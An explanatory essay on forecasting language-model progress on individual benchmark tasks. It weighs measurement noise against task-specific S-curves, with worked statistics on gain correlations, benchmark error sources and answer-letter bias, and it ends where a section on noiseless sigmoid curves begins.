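# Noise or Sigmoid Curves: Why AI Progress on Individual Tasks Looks Unpredictable

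## The 2022 finding and the two explanations

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, improve as their developers make them larger. Their average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Most people who want to forecast AI care about something narrower, such as how large a model has to be before it can pass a chemistry exam or find the bug in a program. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance (2022) tried to forecast progress on individual tasks from results that Google and DeepMind had published. The attempt failed. How much a task's score had risen from one model to the next barely helped predict how much it would rise at the following model.

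Readers of the post offered two main explanations. The first is random noise in the scores. The second is that each task follows a smooth S-shaped curve as models grow, but the curves start rising at different model sizes and rise at different speeds, so even without noise, progress looks random to anyone who looks at only two steps.

### How the comparison works

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with an answer key. The large benchmarks for language models come in parts, and each part with its own score counts as a task. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. BIG-bench is more varied, with one part made up of short sums and another of questions about whether a sentence describes a cause or only a correlation. Scale means the size of a model, usually its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A "7B" model has 7 billion parameters.

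If three models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters score 30%, 42% and 60% on a hypothetical task, the gain from the small model to the medium one is 12 points, and the gain from the medium one to the large one is 18. On a graph with the earlier gain on the horizontal axis and the later gain on the vertical axis, this task is one dot at (12, 18), and sixty tasks form a cloud of sixty dots.

The gain correlation is the correlation of that cloud, a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if the dots lie near a rising straight line, meaning that tasks with large gains at one step tend to have large gains at the next. It is close to −1 if they lie near a falling line, and close to 0 if no straight line fits much better than a flat one. The square of the correlation, R², is the share of the variation in the later gains that a straight line fitted through the cloud accounts for. It does not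 show whether the line rises or falls.

### What Vance found

Vance began with DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters whose developers had also published scores for smaller versions. For each BIG-bench task, she plotted the gain from a small version to the 7B version against the gain from 7B to 280B. She found no correlation between the two gains, and the same was true for the MMLU tasks.

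Tasks that had improved quickly on the way to Gopher were no more likely to improve quickly from Gopher to Chinchilla, its successor at DeepMind. This comparison differs from the others in that Chinchilla is the smaller model (70 billion parameters) and scores better because it was trained on much more text. This makes it a harder test, because gains have to persist across a change in training recipe.

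Google's PaLM allows a cleaner test because each step up in size, from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters, is roughly eightfold, while the step from Gopher's 7B version to the full model is fortyfold. Vance compared the gains from 8B to 62B with the gains from 62B to 540B and got an R² of 0.04. Another 30 language-understanding tasks from the PaLM paper looked the same to her.

An R² of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2, which improves a forecast very little. Suppose that the later gains vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. A forecaster who guesses the average gain for every task will have a typical error of 10 points, and using the earlier gain will reduce that error to 9.8.

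The post describes the correlation as "always zero", which is a bit stronger than the data allow. With sixty independent tasks, a true correlation of zero will produce measured values between about −0.25 and 0.25 in nineteen cases out of twenty, so a weak relationship could easily go undetected in these plots. One commenter thought that PaLM's numbers looked positively correlated. Another objected to counting the tasks as independent, since all the dots in a plot come from the same few trained models. On that view, a plot with 62 tasks is closer to one observation than to 62. These objections don't make the forecast work, but they do make "weak" a safer description of the correlation than "zero".

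A commenter named Tamay pointed out one clear exception. The correlation is negative among the smallest Gopher models, where one predicts the 7B version from the 1B version, so tasks that did unusually well at one step tended to do badly at the next. Vance added this to the post and suggested that models of that size are too small for scale to help yet, which would leave only noise in the differences between them.

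Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM are old models now, but forecasters still face much the same problem. They have a handful of earlier scores on each task and want to predict how a new model will do. People also still argue over S-curves in technology. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* discusses the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" and grants that it is technically true, since every growing process eventually runs into some limit. But forecasters need to know when growth will slow, which the slogan doesn't specify.

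### Noise

On the noise explanation, each score falls somewhere around the model's true ability. A model may happen to know the answers to the particular questions on the test, or guess well on the ones it does not know. This error is called measurement noise. It would come out differently if someone repeated the measurement, and it does not carry over to the next model. Enough of it will hide any real pattern in the gains. Vance considered this explanation but doubted it, because noisy scores should produce a negative correlation, as in the smallest Gopher models, and she kept finding one near zero.

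She also raised the possibility of another kind of randomness, in which ability on a task might grow like a stock market index. An index tends to rise over the years, but its last move is of little use for predicting its next one, and each move carries over into later values. Similarly, a persistent random gain is an unpredictable change in true ability that later models keep. It is easy to confuse with measurement noise because both look like scatter on a plot, but the two affect successive gains differently. A lucky score at the medium size inflates the gain just before it and shrinks the gain just after it. A persistent random gain raises the medium and large models alike, so it does not affect the gain between them.

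### A different S-curve for every task

A sigmoid curve is an S-shaped curve: flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an epidemic, which spreads slowly while few people carry the disease, then very fast, then slowly again once hardly anyone is left to infect. For a task, the flat start is the range of model sizes at which models are just guessing, and the flat end is the range at which they have learned nearly everything the test can measure. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

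score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the model's scale on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase in size is an equal step. The floor is the lowest score the curve approaches, often the score from random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options. The ceiling is the highest score the curve approaches, and it can be below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. The midpoint, m, is the scale at which the curve is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. The growth rate, k, sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

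Three invented tasks show how such curves can look jumbled without any noise. All three have a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and the same growth rate (k = 4 for each tenfold increase in size), and they differ only in their midpoints.

| Task | Midpoint | Score at 8B | Score at 62B | Score at 540B | Gain, 8B to 62B | Gain, 62B to 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20B | 37.7% | 90.8% | 99.8% | 53.1 | 9.0 |
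| B | 200B | 25.3% | 33.7% | 88.7% | 8.4 | 55.0 |
| C | 2,000B | 25.0% | 25.2% | 32.0% | 0.2 | 6.8 |

Task A has a huge gain and then a small one, because it has nearly reached its ceiling. Task B has a small gain and then a huge one. Task C has two very small gains. One formula generated every number in the table, but somebody who saw only the last two columns might well conclude that progress is random.

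Several commenters proposed something along these lines. Kaarel gave the most precise version, in which every task follows a deterministic logistic function with a randomly drawn midpoint and growth rate. Halfway through the comment, however, Kaarel lost confidence that a large collection of such tasks would give a correlation near zero, and ended up wondering whether noise was swamping the correlations after all.

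A natural way to check whether scores follow a logistic curve is to convert them to logits. The logit of a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. On this scale, going from 88% to 95% is about as large a gain as going from 50% to 73%, which makes some sense, since the last few questions are usually the hard ones. The logit turns a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1 into a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A curve with a different floor or ceiling must first be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

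Several readers therefore suggested that Vance replace her percentages with logits, which should reveal the correlation if the only problem was that percentages compress differences near the top and bottom of the range. She tried this on Gopher's scores and still found no correlation. For MMLU, she first subtracted 14 points from every score to allow for the floor, 14% being the lowest result of any model on any task, and again found none. Another commenter rescaled PaLM's scores on language-understanding tasks, using a common floor of about 13% and a common ceiling of about 95%, and reported that prediction improved slightly but was "still confusingly low". These results are evidence against the idea that a poor choice of units caused the whole problem. They are weaker evidence against the sigmoid explanation, because using a single floor and ceiling for all tasks straightens only the curves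 that have that floor and ceiling.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Commenters on the post use "unpredictable" in at least three senses, and much of their disagreement comes from switching between them.

Vance's regression tested only whether a task's last gain predicts its next one. It may not, but a low R² in such a test is consistent with both explanations. As Kaarel observed, noise in the formal sense must dominate whenever a correlation is small, because statisticians use the word for everything the fitted line doesn't explain. That includes lucky guesses, but also orderly differences between the midpoints of the tasks' sigmoid curves.

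A much stronger claim is that the next gain is unpredictable from the task's whole earlier curve, meaning its scores at every smaller size. Task B in the table is unpredictable in the weaker sense but not in this one. After rescaling, its scores at 8B and 62B have logits of −5.6 and −2.0. A straight line through those two points reaches 1.7 at 540B, which converts back to 89%, the correct score. The calculation works only because the scores are exact and the floor and ceiling are known. At 8B the score is about a quarter of a percentage point above guessing, and on a hundred-question test each answer is worth a whole point. One more wrong answer would put the score below the floor, where the logit is undefined.

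One commenter on Vance's post tried a rough version of this with the MMLU scores from the Chinchilla paper, predicting the largest model's accuracy from the accuracies of three smaller ones. The three together explained 8% of the variation, while the second-largest model alone explained 7%. These low figures are weak evidence that progress is unpredictable because, as the commenter then noticed, the smaller models were scoring at about chance level. Their part of the curve was flat, so it showed no trend to extrapolate.

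The strongest claim is that no information would help predict performance on a task, such as scores on related tasks, results on single questions, copies of a model saved partway through training, or models of in-between sizes. A regression on two columns of published scores cannot establish this, and the sigmoid explanation contradicts it. One commenter who favoured S-curves argued that smaller steps in model size would show where each task is on its curve, but that only the people who train the models have those intermediate results. The company that builds a model could then predict its performance on a task even if people waiting for the public release could not.

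## Where noise in benchmark scores comes from and how large it is

Noise can explain Vance's result only if it is large compared with the gains. A random error of 2 points can hide a gain of 3 points but hardly matters for a gain of 30. The size of the error depends on what changes between measurements. Someone could write new questions, reword the prompt, have the model answer again, test a copy saved slightly earlier in training, or train the whole model again.

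| Source | Why the score could have been different | Does repeating the same test remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Other questions on the same subject might suit the model better or worse | No, but adding questions shrinks it |
| Prompt and answer format | Another wording, or another way of giving the answer, can raise or lower the score | No, but averaging over several formats shrinks it |
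| Sampling of the output | Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt can go differently | Yes, with enough attempts to average |
| Training checkpoint | Scores wobble between one saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and the next | No, but averaging over neighbouring checkpoints shrinks it |
| Training seed | The seed sets the random numbers that training starts from, and often the order of the training text | No, but training several models and averaging their scores shrinks it |

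On multiple-choice tests, researchers often avoid sampling and check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. A rerun then gives practically the same score, but that score still contains the other four errors.

### The number of questions

Suppose a model answers each of a test's n questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between the measured score and p, is √(p(1−p)/n). The measured score will fall within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

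MMLU's subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions. If a model has a 27% chance of answering each question correctly, slightly better than guessing, the standard error of its score on a 100-question subject is √(0.27 × 0.73/100) = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. It could easily score anything from 18% to 36%. On the subject with 1,534 questions, the standard error is 1.1 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so fifteen times as many questions cut it only to about a quarter.

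A gain between two scores contains the errors of both. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is √2 times that of a single score, or 6.3 points on the small subject and 1.6 on the large one. The formula understates the error when questions come in groups. If five questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong, so the test has fewer independent questions than its total number of questions.

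### Two models, the same questions

The two errors usually aren't independent, however, because both models answer the same questions. If the test happens to be easy, both scores come out too high, and this part of the error disappears when one subtracts one score from the other. In symbols:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Var is the variance (the square of the standard error) and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the models tend to get the same questions right.

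Suppose a small model gets 50 of 100 questions right and a larger one gets 60. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of this 10-point gain would be 7 points. But suppose the larger model got 13 questions right that the small one missed, and missed 3 that the small one got right. On the other 84, both models were right or both were wrong, and the standard error calculated from the question-by-question differences is only 3.9 points. Evan Miller recommends this paired calculation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and it needs no data beyond the models' answers to each question.

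In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when comparing two models that each solve about half of them. Without pairing, the models' scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score.

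Pairing helps much less when the models know almost nothing. Two models that guess independently agree only by chance, so there is no shared error to subtract, and the standard error of the gain on a 100-question subject stays at the full 6.3 points.

### Answer formats and favourite letters

Changing a benchmark's format can move a score by more than any of these errors. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, tested models on MMLU in two formats. In the standard format, the model sees all four options and answers with a letter. In the cloze format, it sees only the question, and its answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. Their own 7B models averaged 25.9% with letters, which is about chance, and 37.5% with cloze. The much stronger Llama 3 70B did better with letters (78.7%) than with cloze (60.6%).

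The answer format can still mislead forecasters when it is the same for every model. Madaan and colleagues also trained a 13B model whose letter score jumped suddenly after about 800 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, overtaking its cloze score. Some of that jump probably came from learning how to answer with a letter, but a forecaster with only the letter scores might think the model had suddenly learned the subjects.

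Before they learn this, many weak models favour one letter. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) describes small models that always answered "A", even after the researchers shuffled the options. One possible reason is that "A" is a common first word in English sentences. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) supports this explanation, because small models in its experiments preferred "I" when the labels included both "A" and "I".

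*CARTE* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge about France, shows that the problem persists. One weak model mostly picked "D", and others favoured "C", "B" or "A". Putting a few solved examples in the prompt removed most of the bias from models not yet trained as chatbots, except those that scored at chance level.

If a model always gives the same letter, its score is the share of questions for which that letter is correct. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists these shares for MMLU. Of the 100 questions in college chemistry, 18 have the answer C and 41 have the answer D. If a small model always answers C and the next larger one always answers D, the score rises by 23 points, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions. In abstract algebra, where C is correct 31 times and D 21 times, the same switch lowers the score by 10 points.

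Such a change is neither progress nor sampling error. Rerunning the test gives the same 41%, and the binomial formula doesn't account for the change because it assumes that the model's errors on different questions are independent. The effect is much smaller on the whole benchmark. According to the counts in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), always answering A would score 22.9% on MMLU and always answering D would score 26.9%. But Vance plotted individual subjects, where the correct answers can be much less evenly spread across the letters.

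*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models from 1.7 billion parameters upwards favour a particular answer letter. It moves every correct answer to A, then to B, and so on, and compares the scores. A model without a preference should score about the same each time.

### Repeated runs of agents

Sampling matters most for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools, because an early choice can affect every later step. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

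Averaging over many tasks greatly reduces this noise but does not remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It tested three models with two sets of tools and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One combination averaged 23.9%, with single runs from 21.4% to 26.4%.

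Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always pick the most probable word, did not reduce the variation between runs. Rounding errors and the way servers process requests together still cause small differences. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then try different solutions.

The standard deviation between runs was typically 1 to 2 points, so a single run can't establish that a new agent is 2 points better than an old one. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate from the same experiments that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Rerunning an agent on the same 500 problems also doesn't show whether another 500 would have been easier, so the uncertainty about its general ability is even larger.

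### Training the same model again

Madaan and colleagues measured the effect of the training seed by training ten 7B models that differed only in that seed. The table compares the standard deviation of the models' scores with the standard error from the limited number of questions. The standard error is the published 95% margin divided by 1.96.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from the questions |
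|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU, letters | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Most of these seed effects are smaller than the error from the questions, as expected, because all ten models were tested on the same questions. The exception is MMLU with lettered answers, where the seed effect is larger than that error. If each model had guessed independently on every question, the scores would have varied by only about 0.37 points. A larger spread means that a model's errors were correlated across questions, as they would be if different seeds biased the models towards different letters. The cloze format has no letters, and its spread is below the error from the questions. This doesn't prove that letters were the cause,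 since the models also answered more questions correctly in the cloze format.

Newer measurements suggest that averages over many tasks are quite stable. Three 3B models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the average score on a group of tasks had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.56 points between training seeds, for 1.3B and 3.3B models.

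Scores on single tasks vary more between training runs than average scores do. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes three versions of a 1.6B model that differed only in the text used for the last tenth of training. Their average scores differed by 0.2 points, but their scores on a test of common sense differed by 1.7 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences on several benchmarks among 1.3B models trained with eight different random seeds, even when all of them saw the training text in the same order.

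Benchmark scores can also vary with the random seed used in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variance was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show.

Most of these figures come from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, because few people can afford to train a large model several times just to measure noise. The figures also describe ordinary scatter around an average, not the rarer cases in which a model learns a skill with some random seeds but not with others.

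### Comparing noise with real differences

*Signal and Noise* (2025), by David Heineman and seven colleagues at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), proposes a way to measure this kind of noise with less computation. It defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, and the benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation. It divides both by the average score. The signal-to-noise ratio then shows how large the differences between models are compared with the variation in a single model's score.

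This measure leaves out the error from the choice of questions, since every checkpoint is tested on the same ones, but it seems to capture the effect of the training seed. The team trained ten 1B models with different initial weights and ten with the training text in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these models, with correlations of at least 0.9.

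The main analysis covers 30 benchmarks and 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters, though Ai2's summary counts 465 models. The team tested whether the ratio predicts how useful a benchmark is for two purposes.

The first was choosing training data. Developers often train small models on different collections of text and use the best collection for a large model. The team did this with 25 collections, compared them in pairs, and checked how often the collection that did better at small scale also did better at large scale. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in how often the small-scale result held at large scale.

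It also accounted for 47% of the variation in forecasting error when the team used small models to predict the scores of a 13B model. The error was below 0.1% on HellaSwag, which has little noise, and 15.7% on MBPP, a noisy set of programming problems. Some of this error is unavoidable, because even a perfect curve can't predict whether noise will raise or lower the 13B model's score at its last checkpoint.

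The ratio depends on which models are being compared. For HellaSwag it was about 40 among models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 8 among those with 32 billion, whose scores were much closer together. For a set of 500 competition maths problems it rose from 0.9 to 4.3. A benchmark separates models best when they are neither all failing nor all scoring near the maximum, and a sigmoid curve is steepest in that middle range.

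To reduce the noise, the team then averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints. This raised the share of correct choices between training collections from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 benchmarks. It also reduced forecasting errors on 20 of the 30, though it made almost no difference on MMLU.

Scoring a model by the probability it gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right and wrong answers, often helped more. On MBPP it raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2 to 42. Adding questions had diminishing returns, which on some benchmarks began after only about 1,000. One benchmark with more than 30,000 machine-written questions had the most noise between checkpoints of the six compared this way. A larger test reduces the noise from luck on individual questions, but not the noise from changes during training that affect many questions at once.

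Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark also worked. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios had a higher combined ratio than all 57 subjects. Using only those 16 identified the better training data 2.6 percentage points more often and reduced forecasting error by 32%. The team suspected that some of the discarded subjects were badly made. Of 20 subjects known to have mistakes in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak support, since about 7 would be there by chance. Dropping noisy subjects is also little help to someone who wants to forecast progress in college chemistry, because they need that subject's scores even if they are noisy.

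## What noise predicts for successive gains

When a small, a medium and a large model are tested on the same task, measurement error in the medium model's score adds to one gain exactly what it takes from the other, because both gains depend on that score. Suppose the models' true abilities are 30%, 40% and 50%, so that both gains are 10 points. If lucky guesses raise the medium model's score to 45%, the gains become 15 and 5 points. If unlucky guesses lower it to 35%, they become 5 and 15.

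This is regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary measurement to follow an unusually high or low one. The medium model's error enters both gains of every task, with opposite signs, so it tilts the whole cloud of dots downwards. This happens whether or not Vance selected tasks with large early gains, though one commenter on *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* thought such selection was necessary.

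School tests show the same effect. In *Stability of School Building Accountability Scores and Gains*, Linn and Haug (2002) tracked the share of fourth-graders who read proficiently at more than 700 Colorado schools. A new group of children takes the test each year, so a school's score depends partly on which children are in that grade. The change from 1997 to 1998 had a correlation of −0.49 with the change from 1998 to 1999. The change from 1997 to 1999 and the change from 1998 to 2000 have no year's score in common, and their correlation was −0.03.

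### The formula

Write T for a model's true ability on a task and e for the error in its score, with 1, 2 and 3 for the small, medium and large models. Then:

first gain = (T₂ − T₁) + e₂ − e₁

second gain = (T₃ − T₂) + e₃ − e₂

The error e₂ has a plus sign in the first gain and a minus sign in the second. The other two errors each appear in only one gain.

In the simplest version, each task has its own true gain, which is the same at both steps, and V is the variance of these gains across tasks. The errors are independent of each other and of the true gains, and each has variance σ². Errors that all three models share cancel in the subtraction, so σ² covers only errors they don't share.

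The true gain pushes both measured gains in the same direction and contributes V to their covariance. The medium model's error contributes −σ². The variance of each measured gain is V + 2σ², because each contains one true gain and two errors. The gain correlation is the covariance divided by this variance:

gain correlation = (V − σ²) / (V + 2σ²)

If all tasks truly improve at the same pace, V is 0 and the correlation is −σ²/(2σ²), or −1/2. In this model, the correlation can't go lower than that, however large the noise is. If V equals σ², the numerator is 0 and so is the correlation. Without noise, the correlation is V/V, or +1, and each gain predicts the next perfectly.

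The middle case, where V equals σ², is easy to misread because the measured gains are uncorrelated even though the true gains are identical from one step to the next. Another commenter on Vance's post pointed out that pure noise would have produced negative correlations, so a correlation near zero means there is some real signal, about enough to counteract the noise.

Real steps are rarely equal. A more general formula allows the true gains to have a different variance at each step, V₁ and V₂, and a covariance C between the steps:

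gain correlation = (C − σ²) / √((V₁ + 2σ²)(V₂ + 2σ²))

The medium model's error still subtracts σ² from the numerator, but V₂ appears only in the denominator. If the true gains at the second step vary greatly between tasks, and C doesn't grow with that variation, the correlation shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the small and medium models are both guessing, so V₁ and C are 0, and σ is 4 points. The correlation is −0.44 if the true gains at the second step have a standard deviation of 3 points, and −0.14 if they have one of 20 points. The first gain is entirely noise in both cases, but with a standard deviation of 20 points, a plot of sixty tasks could easily show no correlation.

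### Vance's argument against noise

Vance replied to several readers who blamed noise. Her argument has four steps:

1. If scores are very noisy, a task that does unusually well at one step will tend to do badly at the next.
2. This reversal makes the gain correlation negative.
3. The measured correlations are about zero.
4. Real differences between tasks could offset the reversal, but it is unlikely that the two would cancel exactly every time.

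She supported this with a simulation of 60 tasks, varying how much the tasks differ in how well they scale relative to how noisy each model's score is. With a lot of noise, the correlation was negative, and she reported that it was "pretty unusual to get exactly zero". She also plotted the gains between simulated runs drawn from a single bell curve, so that no run was truly better than another, and again got a negative correlation.

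The simulation agrees with the formula and is good evidence against the simplest noise explanation, in which all tasks truly improve at the same pace and only luck separates them. Under that explanation, the expected correlation is −0.5. With sixty independent tasks, the measured value should fall between about −0.67 and −0.28 95% of the time, so a value near zero would be very surprising.

But few people would defend that explanation. If the tasks also differ in their true gains, noise could still be large enough to ruin the forecast, and the argument is weaker in that case.

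### Gwern's reply

The most detailed criticism came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who has written a lot about neural network scaling. Gwern argued that Vance's plots combine errors from the choice of questions and from the training seed, and that the models in each comparison cover only a narrow range of sizes. Gwern said the method was "deflating everything by measurement error so far towards zero" that the lack of a clear pattern wasn't surprising.

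Vance answered that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. Gwern had described how noise increases the denominator of the correlation formula, which weakens the correlation. In most statistical problems this is the only effect, because the errors in the two quantities are independent. But successive gains share an error, so noise also subtracts σ² from the numerator, which is the effect Vance described. Her point is correct, though the correlation may not be clearly negative, because the subtraction has little effect on it when the denominator is large enough.

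A commenter replying to Vance applied this to Gopher. Capability jumped hugely from the 7B version to the full model, so the commenter didn't expect regression to the mean to dominate there. This effect should appear where both steps are small, and Tamay found the negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models. This explains both results without requiring anything to cancel exactly.

Vance had some evidence that the small models were not all guessing. After converting Gopher's scores to logits, she found a highly significant difference between the 400-million-parameter model and the 7B model (p = 0.0000006). But that test compares average scores, while the gain correlation depends on how much the gains vary between tasks. If every task had truly improved by 3 points, the average would have risen, but V₁ would still be zero.

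### Does the cancellation have to be exact?

Vance was right that an exact cancellation of signal and noise in plot after plot would be strange, but her plots can't show whether the cancellation is exact or only rough. With sixty tasks, the correlation has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way. In the equal-step formula, the correlation stays within that margin of zero whenever V is between 0.4 and 2 times σ². If σ is 4.4 points, the standard error of a near-chance score on a 100-question exam, the standard deviation of the true gains could be anywhere from 2.8 to 6.2 points.

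That range is fairly wide, but it would still be something of a coincidence for the ratio to fall within it repeatedly, because the ratio depends on the number of questions, the difference in size between the models and how gradually a task improves, all of which varied between Vance's plots. The ratio at which signal and noise cancel also changes when the steps are unequal. If tasks improve in proportion to the length of the step and the second step is twice as long as the first, signal and noise cancel when V, the variance over the shorter step, is half of σ². Cancellation alone is therefore a somewhat strained explanation of all the plots. It is more plausible when combined with large, uneven gains at the second step, which bring the correlation close to zero over a much wider range of noise levels.

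Two effects offset each other in an experiment published a year before Vance's post, although noise was not the main cause. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model far smaller than Gopher's 7B version. For each model size, they did ten training runs and fine-tuned the result of each run five times, which produced fifty models. They could then measure how often models of a given size answered each question correctly, which averages out much of the random variation between models.

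On a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Zhong and colleagues found no correlation between a question's gain from the mini to the medium model size and its gain from medium to large. They attributed this partly to the limits of the accuracy scale, since a question that rises from 0% to 100% at the first step can't rise any further at the second. They therefore sorted the questions into ten groups by the medium models' accuracy and found a positive correlation within every group, ranging from 0.03 to 0.33. With model sizes closer together, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.40.

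Leftover noise can't easily explain these positive values, because noise pushes the correlation down even among questions with the same measured accuracy at the medium size. Within such a group, the questions on which the medium models were lucky tend to have lower scores at both the small and the large size, which makes their first gain larger and their second gain smaller. The earlier gains therefore contained some information about the later ones, even though the overall correlation was zero. However, single questions differ from whole tasks, and correlations of this size would still leave most of the later gains unexplained.

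### How many independent results are there?

A consistent zero is more impressive when there were more chances to get a different result. Vance had five main plots with dozens of tasks in each, but a commenter, Gwern, objected to counting those tasks as independent. Gwern argued that splitting the same benchmark into 100,000 individual questions would not produce 100,000 independent results.

Vance responded that the division into tasks isn't arbitrary, since two sums resemble each other much more than a sum resembles a question about causes. That is a fair defence of using tasks, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent. Luck on one exam's questions is usually unrelated to luck on another's, but luck in a training run can affect many tasks together. If the medium model happens to turn out well at mathematics, its scores on algebra, statistics and physics may all be too high,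 and all three tasks will show a large gain followed by a small one.

An error that raises the medium model's score by the same amount on every task doesn't change the correlation, because it moves all the dots together. An error that affects only a group of related tasks can change the correlation, and it can only be averaged out by training more models, not by adding more tasks from that group.

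Vance's five plots come from only three sequences of models: one within Gopher, one from Gopher to Chinchilla, and one within PaLM. The two plots within Gopher share a medium model, and the two within PaLM share another. Plots that share a model still add some evidence, because their benchmarks differ in questions and in amount of noise. But the five plots are weaker evidence of a general law than five plots from fifteen separately trained models would be.

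### Progress that resembles a share price

Vance's comparison with a stock market index treats a task's score as a submartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never below its present one. She also mentioned company profits and said that, according to the literature, fast recent growth in them doesn't predict fast future growth.

The usual model for persistent random gains is a random walk with drift. At each step, true ability rises by an average amount, the drift, plus a random amount independent of earlier ones. In the example at the start of this section, a measurement error of 5 points at the medium size turned scores of 30%, 40% and 50% into 30%, 45% and 50%. If the medium model had truly gained 5 extra points, and the large model had kept them, the scores would be 30%, 45% and 55%. The first gain would still be 15 points, but the second would be the normal 10 instead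 of 5.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares the two kinds of randomness in technology costs. In the trend model, random shocks push the cost temporarily above or below a fixed line. In the random walk, the shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they go, even if the forecaster knows the drift perfectly. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk for their 53 technologies because it gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

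Adding persistent random gains with variance W at each step to the equal-step formula gives:

gain correlation = (V − σ²) / (V + W + 2σ²)

W appears only in the denominator, because a persistent random gain at one step is unrelated to the gain at the next. If V and σ² are both 0, the correlation is 0 for any W. This explains Vance's result without assuming that a positive and a negative effect cancel out.

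When all tasks have the same drift, V is 0, and the correlation shows how much of the variation in gains is temporary. Kane and Staiger (2002) used this reasoning to study North Carolina schools in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*. Purely temporary changes would give a correlation of −0.5 between one year's change and the next, and purely permanent ones would give 0. The correlation for fourth-grade mathematics scores was −0.37, which is 74% of −0.5, so they concluded that about 74% of the variance in the changes was temporary. By the same reasoning, a gain correlation of −0.1 for language models would mean that noise accounts for 20% of the variance in gains.

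The random walk, however, requires tasks to have a similar average pace. If some drift upwards quickly and others slowly, V is no longer 0 and the correlation becomes positive. The technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied differ enormously in pace. The cost of transistors fell by about 40% a year and that of milk by about 2%, so it was easy to guess which would fall faster the next year. Vance had expected language tasks to divide into easy and hard ones in the same way. For a random walk to explain her result, such differences must be small compared with the random gains.

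It is also less obvious why random gains should persist in language models than in share prices. Tomorrow's share price starts from today's, but developers trained each size of Gopher and PaLM from scratch, so luck in training the medium model didn't carry over to the large one. Run-to-run variation therefore acts like measurement noise in these formulas. A random gain would persist only if its cause also affected all larger models. For example, models might become able to do a task once they reach a certain size. The gain would then be random only in the sense that forecasters didn't know that size in advance.

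## What noiseless sigmoid curves predict for successive gains

In the sigmoid explanation, a task becomes doable at the model size where its curve reaches its midpoint. We can calculate whether noiseless curves with different midpoints and growth rates would give a correlation near zero between successive gains. Kaarel began this calculation in the comments on *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* but didn't finish it.

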